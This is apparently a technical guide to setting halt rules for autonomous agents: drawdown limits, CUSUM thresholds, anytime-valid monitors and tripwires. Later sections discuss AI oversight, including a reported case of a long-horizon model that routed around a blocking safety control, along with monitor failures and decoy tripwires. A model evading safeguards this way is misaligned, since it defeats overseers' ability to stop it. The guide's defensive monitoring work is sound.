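Real returns have fat tails, so extreme days are more common than under a normal distribution. Their volatility also clusters, so volatile days tend to follow volatile days. To see how much this matters, Landolfi simulated several trading styles over three years, all with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility.

| Simulated agent | Median maximum drawdown | 90th percentile | 90th percentile compared with the basic model |
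|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| Market-neutral: symmetric returns, moderately fat tails | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Trend-following: many small losses, a few large gains | 1.24 | 1.97 | 1.05 |
| Short-volatility: many small gains, a few large losses | 1.05 | 2.48 | 1.32 |
| Basic model with an uncertain Sharpe ratio | 1.18 | 2.32 | 1.23 |

The drawdowns of the short-volatility agent, which behaves like a seller of options, are the easiest to misjudge. Its typical drawdown is shallower than the basic model's, but its bad drawdowns are a third deeper, so a limit based on a calm first year would probably be too tight. Landolfi changed several features at once for each style, so the simulation can't separate the effects of fat tails and clustering. It does show that the combination matters much more when the extreme days are mostly losses.

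In Landolfi's figures, the 90th percentile drawdown for short-volatility agents is 0.43 yearly volatilities above the basic model's at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and 0.93 above it at a ratio of 2. The gap is larger at the higher ratio, although Landolfi writes that the differences between styles are largest at low Sharpe ratios. An operator whose option-selling agent has a high Sharpe ratio should therefore be especially wary of limits taken from the basic model.

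The last row of the table applies to everyone, because operators only ever have an estimate of the Sharpe ratio. Landolfi uses this approximation for its standard error:

standard error = √((1 + Sharpe ratio² / 2) / years of data)

A Sharpe ratio of 1 estimated from three years of data has a standard error of 0.71, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Reducing the error to 0.25 would take 24 years of data. This uncertainty matters even more for a fixed limit, because it raises the 90th percentile of the largest loss below the starting value by 48 percent.

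Persistence, the tendency of gains to follow gains and losses to follow losses, causes another problem. Operators usually estimate yearly volatility by multiplying daily volatility by the square root of the number of trading days, which is correct only if daily returns are uncorrelated. In Landolfi's simulation of mild but long-lasting persistence, the 90th percentile of maximum drawdown was twice the basic model's. Nearly all of the increase came from the faulty conversion, so an operator who suspects persistence should also measure volatility over months.

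Bailey and López de Prado conclude in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule* that ignoring serial correlation can understate a hedge fund strategy's potential losses by as much as 70 percent. They estimate that some funds may be firing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend to.

The "triple penance" in their title means that, with no correlation between periods, an agent on a bad path takes three times as long to recover as it took to reach its lowest point. A path z standard deviations below average is at μt − z√t after t years. It reaches its lowest point at t = z²/4μ² and returns to zero at t = z²/μ², four times as long after the start. With a Sharpe ratio of μ = 1 and z = 1.645, which marks the worst 5 percent of outcomes at each date, the loss grows for eight months and the account takes two more years to break even. An operator who can't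 wait that long should expect to halt some sound agents near their lowest point.

### How long a limit takes to fire

The same model gives the average time before a drawdown limit fires, both for healthy agents and for agents that no longer make money. *A Stopped Brownian Motion Formula* (Taylor, 1975) solved the problem for Brownian motion, and *Formulas for Stopped Diffusion Processes with Stopping Times Based on the Maximum* (Lehoczky, 1977) extended the solution to a wider class of random processes.

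The average takes only a few lines to derive. Let T(y) be the average time left until the limit fires when the drawdown is y. During a short interval dt, the drawdown shrinks by μ dt on average, because the account drifts upward, and also changes randomly with variance σ² dt. The average time left must fall by exactly the dt that has passed, which gives the equation:

(σ²/2) T''(y) − μ T'(y) + 1 = 0

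The limit fires as soon as the drawdown reaches D, so T(D) = 0. At a new peak the drawdown is zero and can't fall any further, which requires T'(0) = 0. Solving for the slope under this second condition gives:

T'(y) = (1 − e^(2μy/σ²)) / μ

Integrating the slope from 0 to D and using T(D) = 0 gives the average time from a fresh peak:

T(0) = (σ²/2μ²)(e^a − 1 − a), where a = 2μD/σ²

*On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (Landriault, Li and Zhang, 2014) gives the same formula, which simplifies to D²/σ² when there is no trend. The table applies it to three limits, measured in yearly volatilities.

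| Limit | Healthy agent, Sharpe ratio 1 | Agent with no edge, Sharpe ratio 0 | Losing agent, Sharpe ratio −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.38 years |
| 1.32 | 5.2 years | 1.7 years | 0.86 years |
| 2.00 | 24.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.5 years |

At 10 percent volatility, a 13.2 percent limit lets an agent with no edge run for 1.7 years on average. Even an agent that loses 10 percent a year runs for more than ten months. Tightening the limit to 7.7 percent stops the agent with no edge after about seven months on average, but it also halts healthy agents about once a year.

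An agent may already be in a drawdown when it loses its edge, which shortens the wait before the stop triggers. If it is halfway to the 13.2 percent limit at that point, the average wait drops from 1.7 years to 1.3.

A breach is also weak evidence that the strategy has failed. A 13.2 percent limit fires only about three times as often on an agent with no edge as on a healthy one. The limit caps the loss, provided the halt ends the exposure, but it detects gradual decay slowly. CUSUM, an anomaly threshold on the running total of shortfalls against expected results, is designed to detect decay more directly.

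Practical evidence on drawdown rules is mixed. In *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, Varma summarises his research on nearly three decades of data from exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share). He found that selling after a set drawdown rarely improved results, because prices often recovered after the sale. A trader who sells after a 10 percent fall, buys back in and sells again after an 11 percent fall has lost about 20 percent, which may be more than they would have lost by holding.

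*Drawdowns* (Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) is more positive about such rules, and argues that they can be particularly useful to investors deciding when to withdraw money from a fund. The two findings may be compatible. A fund that tracks the Japanese stock market has no trading skill to lose, so a halt can only mistime its recovery, but a manager or an agent can lose its skill. Varma runs an investment firm, and his article gives few of the underlying numbers.

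An operator who restarts the agent after a halt has to choose which peak to measure drawdown from. With the old peak, the account is still beyond its limit, so the trigger fires again immediately. Starting a new peak at the current value avoids this, but lets the agent lose another 13.2 percent after each restart. Landriault and colleagues also study a version that ignores further falls until the account regains its old peak, which may never happen. In their model, an agent with a Sharpe ratio of −1 has only a 7 percent chance of recovering from a drawdown of 1.32 times its yearly volatility. A fixed limit on losses from the original capital, which restarts don't change, caps the total loss.

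### Choosing the number

Suppose an operator starts a new agent with $100,000, expects a Sharpe ratio of 1 at 10 percent volatility, and can tolerate a loss of $20,000. The operator subtracts $2,000 for valuation error and the time a halt takes, and sets a fixed limit at a loss of $18,000. To protect profits, the operator also sets a trailing limit of 13.2 percent and plans to review it after a year. The trailing limit has a one-in-ten chance of halting a healthy agent in that time. For the daily limit, the operator starts from the standard deviation of one day's result, which is 10 / √250, or about 0.6 percent of the account. A loss of 2.5 percent in a day is about four times that and probably justifies a halt, although fat tails make such days more common than the model predicts.

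An $8,000 limit would be close to the median first-year drawdown and would halt nearly half of all healthy agents. An operator who can't tolerate a larger loss would do better to halve every position and keep the limit at $8,000. The Sharpe ratio stays roughly the same, but volatility falls to 5 percent, which makes the limit 1.6 times the yearly volatility. Fewer than one in ten healthy agents would fall that far from a peak in the first year.

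The hedge fund Millennium reduces positions in steps. It takes away half a manager's capital after a 5 percent loss, according to eFinancialCareers. Another eFinancialCareers article, *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*, cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that a manager who loses more than 7.5 percent is almost certain to be dismissed.

If an agent halved its positions at a 5 percent drawdown, its volatility would also halve, so the remaining 2.5 percent would be as large relative to volatility as the first 5 percent had been. The agent would have more time to recover but would recover more slowly. Not all large funds use strict limits. According to eFinancialCareers, Citadel does not use a strict stop-loss, and Balyasny describes its approach as more conversational.

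### Limits tuned on past data

Some operators choose a limit by replaying old trades under many settings and keeping the one that would have earned the most. Li, Laryea and Ihlamur (2026) did this in *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm* for a group of 10 to 20 crypto trading agents that share one set of exit rules. Their stop-losses apply to single trades, not the whole account, but choosing an account limit this way raises the same statistical problem.

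The researchers replayed more than 900 closed trades under 8,960 combinations of settings, such as the stop-loss size, when to take profits and how long to hold a position whose price was barely moving. The existing rules, with a 25 percent stop-loss, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.419. The best combination used a 10 percent stop-loss and raised the ratio to 0.525. A second search started from the five best combinations and added rules that adjusted the stops to recent price swings and shrank positions after two losses in a row. This raised the ratio to 0.653.

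Li and colleagues first tried to test the settings out of sample, tuning on the oldest 70 percent of trades and testing on the newest 30 percent. But the newest trades fell in the opening phase of the Iran war, and Sharpe ratios in this test, the only chronological one, went as low as −5. The researchers then shuffled the trades before splitting them, which meant that trades from the same market conditions could end up in both the tuning and test sets. They acknowledge that the search is effectively in-sample and that they didn't correct for the number of settings tried. The 0.653 is therefore not evidence of how the rules would perform on new trades. The researchers had reason to distrust a test dominated by a single crisis, although stop-losses matter most during a crisis.

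Luck alone can make a tuned setting look good. Suppose ten settings all have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.42, and each measured ratio has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the ten will score about 0.57 on average, and that gain of 0.15 is larger than the one the swarm's first search found. The swarm's settings all replay the same trades, so their errors are far from independent, which reduces the gain from luck. But the swarm also tried thousands of settings, which increases it.

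The five best settings in the first search all use a 10 percent stop-loss. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because similar settings profit from the same lucky trades. They also conclude that trailing stops should be closer, but the best setting from their first search trails the price by 3 percent and the one they recommend trails it by 5 percent, both wider than the 2 percent in the existing rules.

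For a stricter test, Peng fixed every setting of a behavioural warning system in advance, then tried it once on a sealed set of accounts. The system did no better than chance, although an earlier, exploratory version of the project had reported a usable warning system.

An operator can also base the limit on how often a healthy agent may be halted, a rate chosen beforehand, instead of searching for the most profitable limit. Landolfi suggests cutting the agent's record of daily returns into blocks long enough to keep runs of bad days together, then joining randomly chosen blocks into thousands of artificial histories. The operator picks the limit that the maximum drawdowns in these histories exceed at the chosen rate. The method can't produce a day worse than the worst one on record, so Landolfi recommends comparing its result with that of a fitted model and using the gap to measure how fragile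 the estimate is. For the swarm, the record should include the war-period trades, because they show how its agents behave in a crisis.

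## Set anomaly thresholds

The simplest anomaly threshold halts the agent when a reading is more than three standard deviations above its average. In a normal distribution, only 0.135 percent of readings are that high, but the trigger checks readings all day, and each check adds to the chance of a false halt.

### Three standard deviations, checked every minute

A US trading day has 390 minutes. If a trigger checks one signal every minute and each check has a 0.00135 chance of a false alarm, it will fire on a healthy agent an average of 390 × 0.00135 = 0.53 times a day. A trigger that checks twenty signals every minute will fire about 10.5 times. If the readings are independent, the single-signal trigger has a 41 percent chance of halting a healthy agent on any given day.

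Raising the threshold reduces false halts if the data are normally distributed. With 97,500 trading minutes in a year of 250 days, a threshold of 4.26 standard deviations would give one false halt a year, and twenty signals would need a threshold of about 4.9 for the same rate. But these numbers depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, where market data rarely follow it. The table shows the results for a fat-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) and for a normal distribution whose volatility has doubled since the operator measured it.

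| Readings of a healthy agent | False halts per year at 3 standard deviations | At 4.26 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 132 | 1 |
| Fat-tailed | 645 | 186 |
| Normal, volatility doubled | 6,514 | 1,617 |

Volatility doesn't usually stay doubled for a year, but even one day of doubled volatility is enough to cause 26 false alarms at the lower threshold. On a day with half the usual volatility, the threshold is six of that day's standard deviations from the average, so the trigger will miss most faults.

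Another remedy is to require two readings in a row more than three standard deviations above the mean. With independent normal readings, this reduces false halts to about one every five and a half years. But if a fault raises the average by one standard deviation, the two-in-a-row rule takes almost 2,000 minutes on average to catch it, or about five trading days, compared with 44 minutes for a single-reading rule.

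### How CUSUM works

Both rules ignore nearly everything the agent did before the latest reading. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for factory inspection that adds the readings up, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The operator first converts each reading to standard deviations from the baseline, which is the signal's normal average:

z = (reading − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

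The running total S starts at zero, and each reading updates it:

new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The trigger fires when S reaches a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k at each step keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Without the floor at zero, S would become negative during a long quiet spell, and a later fault would take longer to raise it to h.

In this invented example, an agent normally sends 40 orders a minute with a standard deviation of 10. The operator has chosen k = 0.5 and h = 5, and a fault begins in the fourth minute.

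| Minute | Orders | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 38 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 56 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 49 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 61 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 44 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 58 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 53 | 1.3 | 5.1 (fires) |

No single minute comes close to 70 orders, which is where a three-standard-deviation rule would fire.

To catch a shift of δ standard deviations, the best allowance is k = δ/2, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains. The reason is that CUSUM measures evidence. Under a normal distribution, the logarithm of how much more likely a reading is after the shift than before it equals:

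δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Apart from the constant δ, this is the z − k that the reading adds to S. A high S means the recent readings fit the fault much better than they fit healthy running.

A higher threshold h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The CUSUM rows below come from tables published by the software company SAS for independent, normally distributed readings. The last row is the single-reading rule.

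| Trigger | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 6 | 2,553 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| One reading above 3 standard deviations | 741 | 161 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

With h = 5, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the single-reading rule and gives fewer false alarms. Its advantage disappears for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, according to JMP, another statistics package. An operator can run both rules on the same signal, with a high single-reading threshold to catch sudden jumps, but their false alarms add up.

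If readings arrive every minute, the 931 readings between false alarms at h = 5 take only 2.4 trading days, so h = 5 is far too low for a trigger that halts the agent. Raising h by one multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two readings to the delay. By a standard approximation, h = 9.6 gives one false halt a year and detects a one-standard-deviation shift in about 20 minutes. The single-reading rule with the same false-halt rate has a threshold of 4.26 standard deviations and takes about 1,800 minutes to detect that shift. For twenty signals with one false halt a year in total, h rises to 12.6 and the delay to about 26 minutes.

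The intervals are averages, and false alarms often come sooner. For a CUSUM with a mean of 370 readings between false alarms, the statistics package SigmaXL gives a median of 255. A trigger set to cause one false halt a year on average can therefore cause one in its second month even if it is set correctly.

Fat tails also cause more false alarms in CUSUM. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a single reading of 5.5 standard deviations fires the trigger. A normal distribution almost never produces such a reading, but the fat-tailed one in the earlier table does so about once in 1,360 readings. Capping z at 3 prevents this because at least two readings then have to be high. Correlation between readings increases false alarms even more than fat tails do. If each minute's reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a rough calculation suggests that the gap between false alarms falls from 931 readings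 to a few dozen.

For this reason the published tables are only a starting point. The operator should run the trigger over a long record of healthy behavior, count the alarms and raise h until the rate is acceptable. But a short record can't confirm a low rate. A year without an alarm is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as three a year.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

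Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to minimise the delay in detecting a change while keeping the average time between false alarms above a chosen level. In 1971 Gary Lorden measured this delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment after the most misleading readings. For CUSUM, that is a fault that begins when S is at zero. He showed that no method can do noticeably better than CUSUM by this measure as the required time between false alarms becomes very long, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure, and not only when that time is very long, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts.

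Both results assume that the readings are independent and that the operator knows their distribution before and after the change. Operators seldom have records of the fault itself, so they have to guess its size to choose k, and the optimality proof covers only faults of the guessed size.

### A drawdown is a CUSUM of losses

A drawdown limit turns out to be a special case of the same method. Let D be the drawdown in dollars, and let x be the loss in the latest period, which is negative when the agent makes a profit. If the account stays below its peak, the loss adds to the drawdown, so the new D is the old D plus x. If a profit lifts the account to a new peak, D is zero. Both cases fit in one line:

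new D = max(0, old D + x)

This is the CUSUM recursion with losses in place of z and with k = 0.

The comparison also shows that a drawdown limit is best suited to detecting an agent that used to earn μ a day on average and now loses μ a day. A day's loss equals its shortfall below μ, minus μ, so a drawdown adds up shortfalls with an allowance of μ. The best allowance is half the shift to be detected, so an allowance of μ best suits a shift of 2μ. An agent that merely stops earning has shifted by only μ. To detect that, the allowance should be μ/2, which means adding up shortfalls below half the expected profit.

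### Fund managers, monitored by CUSUM

*Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers* (Philips, Yashchin and Stein, 2003) applies CUSUM to fund managers' information ratios. The information ratio is like the Sharpe ratio, but it compares the fund with a benchmark, such as a share index, instead of the risk-free rate. According to the abstract on IBM Research's website, investors are often told that it takes 40 years to judge a manager, but CUSUM can detect within 40 months a manager who only matches the benchmark.

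The program *cusumActMgr*, which implements the scheme, is set to detect a fall in the yearly information ratio from 0.5 to zero. A ratio of 0.5 is exceptional over five years or more. The threshold gives an average of 84 months between false alarms and 41 months to detect the fall. A conventional t-test would need 16 years, because that is how long a manager with a ratio of 0.5 takes to reach a t-statistic of 2 (0.5 × √16 = 2).

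The comparison with the t-test makes CUSUM look somewhat better than it is, because one false alarm every seven years is a looser standard of proof than most researchers would accept from a t-test. A comparison with a drawdown limit is more useful to an operator. In the Brownian model of drawdowns, with returns measured against the benchmark, a limit of 1.85 yearly volatilities also gives 84 months between false alarms. At these settings, the limit takes about 41 months to trigger for a manager who has lost all skill, and CUSUM detects the loss less than a month sooner.

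CUSUM's advantage grows slowly as the operator demands fewer false alarms. For an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and thresholds set to give one false alarm every 25 years, the drawdown limit takes 4.0 years on average to detect a loss of edge, and the tuned CUSUM takes 3.7. Checking profits every minute instead of every month wouldn't help much either. The average profit in a minute is tiny compared with its random variation, so the extra readings add almost no information about the trend.

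A less noisy signal helps. One example is slippage, the difference between the price an agent expected and the price it got. If a fault worsens slippage by half a standard deviation per trade, then with k = 0.25 and h = 10, SAS gives 2,072 trades between false alarms and 37 trades to detect the fault. For an agent that makes 20 trades a day, this is a false alarm about every five months and detection in under two days. Monitoring slippage only catches faults that affect it, so the operator still needs the drawdown limit for strategies that execute well but no longer predict anything.

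Later evidence on managers is weak. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tested a version of the scheme on US and global equity funds, with data from 1993 to 2020. All the managers had above-median records before their alarms. Dismissing every manager who set off an alarm would have been right in 52.8 percent of cases, counting a dismissal as right if the manager failed to improve over the next three years. Adding checks against similar managers raised the accuracy to 59.5 percent. The firm has an interest in the method, and no independent party has tested it.

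An alarm can be correct about past performance without predicting the next three years. But the result supports the way IBM's pension fund used alarms. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Three Approaches to Finding Active Manager Skill* (2021), the fund classed managers as good, bad or "we don't know", and reviewed any manager who moved from one class to another.

### Choosing the baseline

Every figure so far depends on knowing the healthy average. The international standard on CUSUM charts (ISO, 2021) distinguishes targets given in advance from those based on past performance. A cooling agent often has a given target, such as a supply temperature of 18°C. A trading agent's order rate or slippage has no natural target, so the operator has to estimate the average from past readings. An average of 16 independent readings can easily be a quarter of a standard deviation off. If the estimate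 is too low by that much, the interval between false alarms at h = 5 falls from 931 readings to 142. With 100 readings, a typical error is a tenth of a standard deviation, and an underestimate of that size still cuts the interval to about 415.

Some signals have a normal level that changes with the time of day. Trading is busier at the open than at lunchtime, and a data centre needs more cooling in the afternoon than at night. *CUSUM Techniques for Timeslot Sequences With Applications to Network Surveillance* (Jeske, 2019) develops CUSUM methods for network measurements whose usual distribution changes with the daily traffic cycle. In a simple version for trading, the operator divides the trading day into thirteen half-hour slots and compares each reading with those from the same slot on earlier days.

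For industrial equipment, it often works better to monitor the difference between a reading and the value expected under current conditions than to monitor the reading itself. A CUSUM on a pump's raw power would fire whenever demand rises, but a CUSUM on the difference between actual power and the power expected at the current flow would not.

A baseline that updates automatically from the data can hide a slow failure by moving along with it. Suppose an agent's slippage worsens by 0.01 standard deviations every day. With a fixed baseline, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the trigger fires by about day 82 even if the random variation cancels out. Now suppose the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each day's reading. The gap between the baseline and the readings stops growing once a tenth of it equals the daily drift, which happens at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 standard deviations. After a year, slippage is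 2.5 standard deviations worse, but the gap is still 0.1, well below the allowance of 0.5.

The operator can keep a frozen copy of the original baseline and order a review when the moving baseline differs from it by more than half a standard deviation. In this example, that happens around day 60.

A moving estimate of volatility has a similar weakness. The source code of *cusumActMgr* (*Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Management*) keeps the reference performance fixed but updates the volatility estimate. It divides each month's return by the volatility estimated before that month, so a sudden loss counts in full. But a loss five times the usual volatility more than doubles the estimate, so the same loss a month later counts for less than half as much. This could delay the stop when an agent fails in several large steps.

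### When normal itself changes

Sometimes the baseline should move, because markets and workloads can change when nothing is wrong with the agent. In *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests look for any change in the average, although in many applications it is unrealistic to expect none. They look instead for changes from a benchmark period that are large enough to matter. The operator has to decide what size of change matters. If slippage normally averages 0.02% and the strategy stays profitable up to 0.04%, the operator can set the trigger to fire only when average slippage exceeds 0.04%.

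The direction of the change matters too. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, highlights a method called Sequential Harmful Shift Detection, which responds to shifts that worsen performance and ignores harmless ones. This seems right for an agent's results, but it is less suitable for an order rate, where an unexplained fall may also mean something has broken.

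Morgan Stanley's peer checks suggest a way to tell a faulty agent from a difficult market. Among managers who had outperformed their peers, and whose peers had a good long-run record, 62.1 percent recovered when the whole peer group had also been doing badly, compared with 40.7 percent when the peers had been doing well. Most agents have no peers, but an operator can run a simple strategy of the same type on paper. If both the agent and the paper strategy lose money, the market is the more likely cause. The drawdown limit should still apply, because the loss is the same whatever caused it.

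AI agents also change internally. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on validating agentic systems, finds that monitors in the literature commonly track drift in the agent's memory and retrieved documents, new versions of its tools, and changes in its environment or workload. The operator usually knows when a tool or model is updated and can start a new baseline then, with smaller positions until there are enough readings. Memory drift has no clear start date, so a frozen baseline is the better protection against it.

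### Anytime-valid monitoring of AI agents

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm. Some recent work aims for a stronger guarantee that caps the probability of any false alarm over the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor anytime α-valid if this probability is at most α, however often the operator looks.

One way to achieve this is to keep a running score, like the winnings from a series of bets that the agent is faulty. Suppose a healthy agent breaks a rule in 5 percent of its tasks and a faulty one in 50 percent. The score starts at 1. A violation multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and a clean task multiplies it by 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.526. For a healthy agent, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.526 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By a theorem about fair bets, the chance that a healthy agent's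 score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Halting at 20 therefore gives α = 0.05.

The lifetime guarantee makes the method slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good work. After 100 tasks with five violations, which is the healthy rate, the score is so close to zero that it would take 23 violations in a row to reach 20. Never letting the score fall below 1 solves this and turns the method into a CUSUM, but it then guarantees only an average of at least 20 tasks between false alarms. The lifetime guarantee suits an agent with a short, fixed job, while CUSUM suits one that runs indefinitely.

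An anytime-valid test still needs a suitable baseline. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* notes that monitoring against a single model learned from data is uninformative, because the model is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm is justified from the start. The operator can instead test against a set of plausible models and raise the alarm only when none of them fits. For the rule-breaking agent, the operator might treat any violation rate up to 8 percent as healthy.

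Researchers have begun to apply these tests to AI agents. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential testing to make verifiers, which judge an agent's work, more reliable. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran monitors on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use software tools. One monitor used the 5 and 50 percent rates above and a threshold of 20, while another spread its bet over several possible violation rates. Because the runs were recorded, neither monitor halted a working agent.

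In 48 of the recorded runs, each followed for four episodes, the agents averaged 2.00 violations with no monitor. The first monitor needs two violations to fire, because one raises the score only to 10, so it could at best have prevented the third and fourth. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch the first violation in a new run, but would double the permitted chance of a false alarm. The paper concludes that statistical monitoring alone cannot make such short deployments safe, and they also need verified runtime checks and limits on what the agent can access.

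## Place tripwires on events that should never happen

A tripwire fires after a single event, whereas statistical monitors usually need several bad readings. Suppose a faulty agent causes the event in 1 percent of its actions and a healthy agent causes it in one action per million. In the betting scheme for rule-breaking agents, one occurrence multiplies the score by 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000, which takes it far past the halting level of 20.

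A tripwire also has no level to tune, so the operator only has to define the event. An order rate can be slightly high or very high, but an agent has either opened a forbidden valve or left it shut.

Once a tripwire fires, it latches, meaning it stays fired until someone resets it. An agent that contacts an unapproved server for half a second looks normal again a second later, so a tripwire that cleared itself would let the agent carry on.

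The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "tripwire" in AI safety with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His tripwires test an AI system, possibly without being detected, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. AI developers also use the word for a capability level at which they promise stronger safeguards. This kind of tripwire concerns what a model can do in general rather than an event during a run.

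### Where to place tripwires

Four classes of event suit most agents. The examples are invented.

| Event | Trading agent | Control agent | Where to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside granted authority | An order for options when the operator has approved only shares | A command to equipment in another part of the plant | The gateway that passes on orders or commands |
| Change to the agent's own limits | A new value for the drawdown limit | A new trip temperature | The system that stores the limits |
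| Contact with an unapproved system | A connection to anything except the broker and the price feeds | A connection to the public internet | The network firewall |
| Loss of the monitoring signal | No recent account reading from the monitor | No recent signal from the safety controller | The gateway, or a relay on the equipment |

A tripwire works best when it detects the effect itself. For example, a position switch on a drain valve detects when the valve opens. A program that searches the agent's output for "drain valve" would fire when the agent mentions the valve in a report, and would miss a command that identifies the valve by number.

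The operator can also plant a decoy, such as a password that no approved task requires, and halt any agent that tries to use it. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 incident report that it was adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but did not describe them.

A blocked action can also be a tripwire event. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a safety control blocked an action by a model built to work on its own for long periods, and the model then achieved the same result through steps the control did not detect. Halting the model at the first block would have prevented this. But agents working normally often run into permission errors, so the operator should reserve the halt for attempts that no approved task could explain.

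Tripwires on single events can miss harm that builds up through permitted steps. OpenAI responded to this problem with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI did not give detection rates or times.

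### When silence causes the halt

A tripwire can't fire if the monitor, the program watching for the event, has crashed. The usual protection is a heartbeat, a short signal the monitor sends at fixed intervals. The gateway accepts the agent's orders only while heartbeats keep arriving, so the agent is halted if they stop. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the handle a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving.

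Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every second and the network loses one in a thousand at random. A gateway that halts the agent at the first missing heartbeat would halt a healthy agent about 86 times a day. One that waits for three missing in a row would do so about once in 32 years and take only two seconds longer to react. Real losses cluster, since a five-second network fault removes five heartbeats in a row, so the operator should use records of actual outages to choose how many missing heartbeats trigger a halt. The operator should also include the wait in the time to halt when setting a loss limit.

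Many exchanges offer a related service called cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a customer's unfilled orders if the connection drops. Some instead use a countdown that the customer's software has to keep renewing, and cancel the orders if it runs out. A countdown also covers software that has frozen with its connection still open, provided the monitor sends the renewals, not a routine that runs whatever state the agent is in.

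Cancel-on-disconnect services generally leave existing positions open, and some exempt certain order types. An operator can check which orders are covered by disconnecting a practice account with outstanding orders. Cancel-on-disconnect would not have stopped Knight's losses, because the firm's router stayed connected and kept sending orders.

A monitor can also keep sending a heartbeat while doing nothing useful. From May 2025 to April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic without the filters meant to block dangerous biological content. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they flagged, so no record showed that flags were missing.

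Anthropic later ran a model over the stored transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. If working filters had raised the same number of flags evenly over the eleven months, there would have been about 3.6 a day, and the chance of three days without one would have been roughly 1 in 45,000. An alarm triggered by three days without a flag could have exposed the fault in its first week. Deliberate tests tend to come in bursts, so a real alarm would need to wait longer before triggering.

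A more direct check is to send the monitor a harmless test event every few minutes and release the next heartbeat only if the monitor detects the event.

### Tripwires do have false halts

A tripwire can halt a healthy agent, for example when an engineer tests the drain valve, a broker moves its service to a new address, or a software update rewrites the file that holds the limits.

Suppose one action in a million sets off a tripwire when nothing is wrong. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would have a false halt about once every 2.7 years. A fleet of 1,000 such agents would have one a day on average, and if each halt stops the whole fleet, the fleet would stop about once a day. If the fleet also has one real violation a year, only about one halt in 366 is genuine, and staff will probably come to assume that each halt is a false alarm.

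Reducing this to one false halt a year requires an innocent match rate of one in 365 million actions. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three years without a false halt. In practice, the operator has to narrow the definition after each false halt, for instance by suspending the valve tripwire during scheduled tests. Halting only when two tripwires fire also reduces false halts, but it misses faults that only one of them detects.

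Monitors that rely on a language model's judgement raise far more alarms. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes one that checks the work of coding agents inside the company and flags around 10,000 cases a week, or about one a minute. A second model removes common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the monitor nor employees found any action in real use that would have contributed significantly to the catastrophic scenarios in the report.

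Halting on every flag would therefore have interrupted work about once a minute without preventing any such catastrophe. It makes more sense to use a model's judgement to pause a single session for review, and to keep automatic halts for events that ordinary code can verify.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

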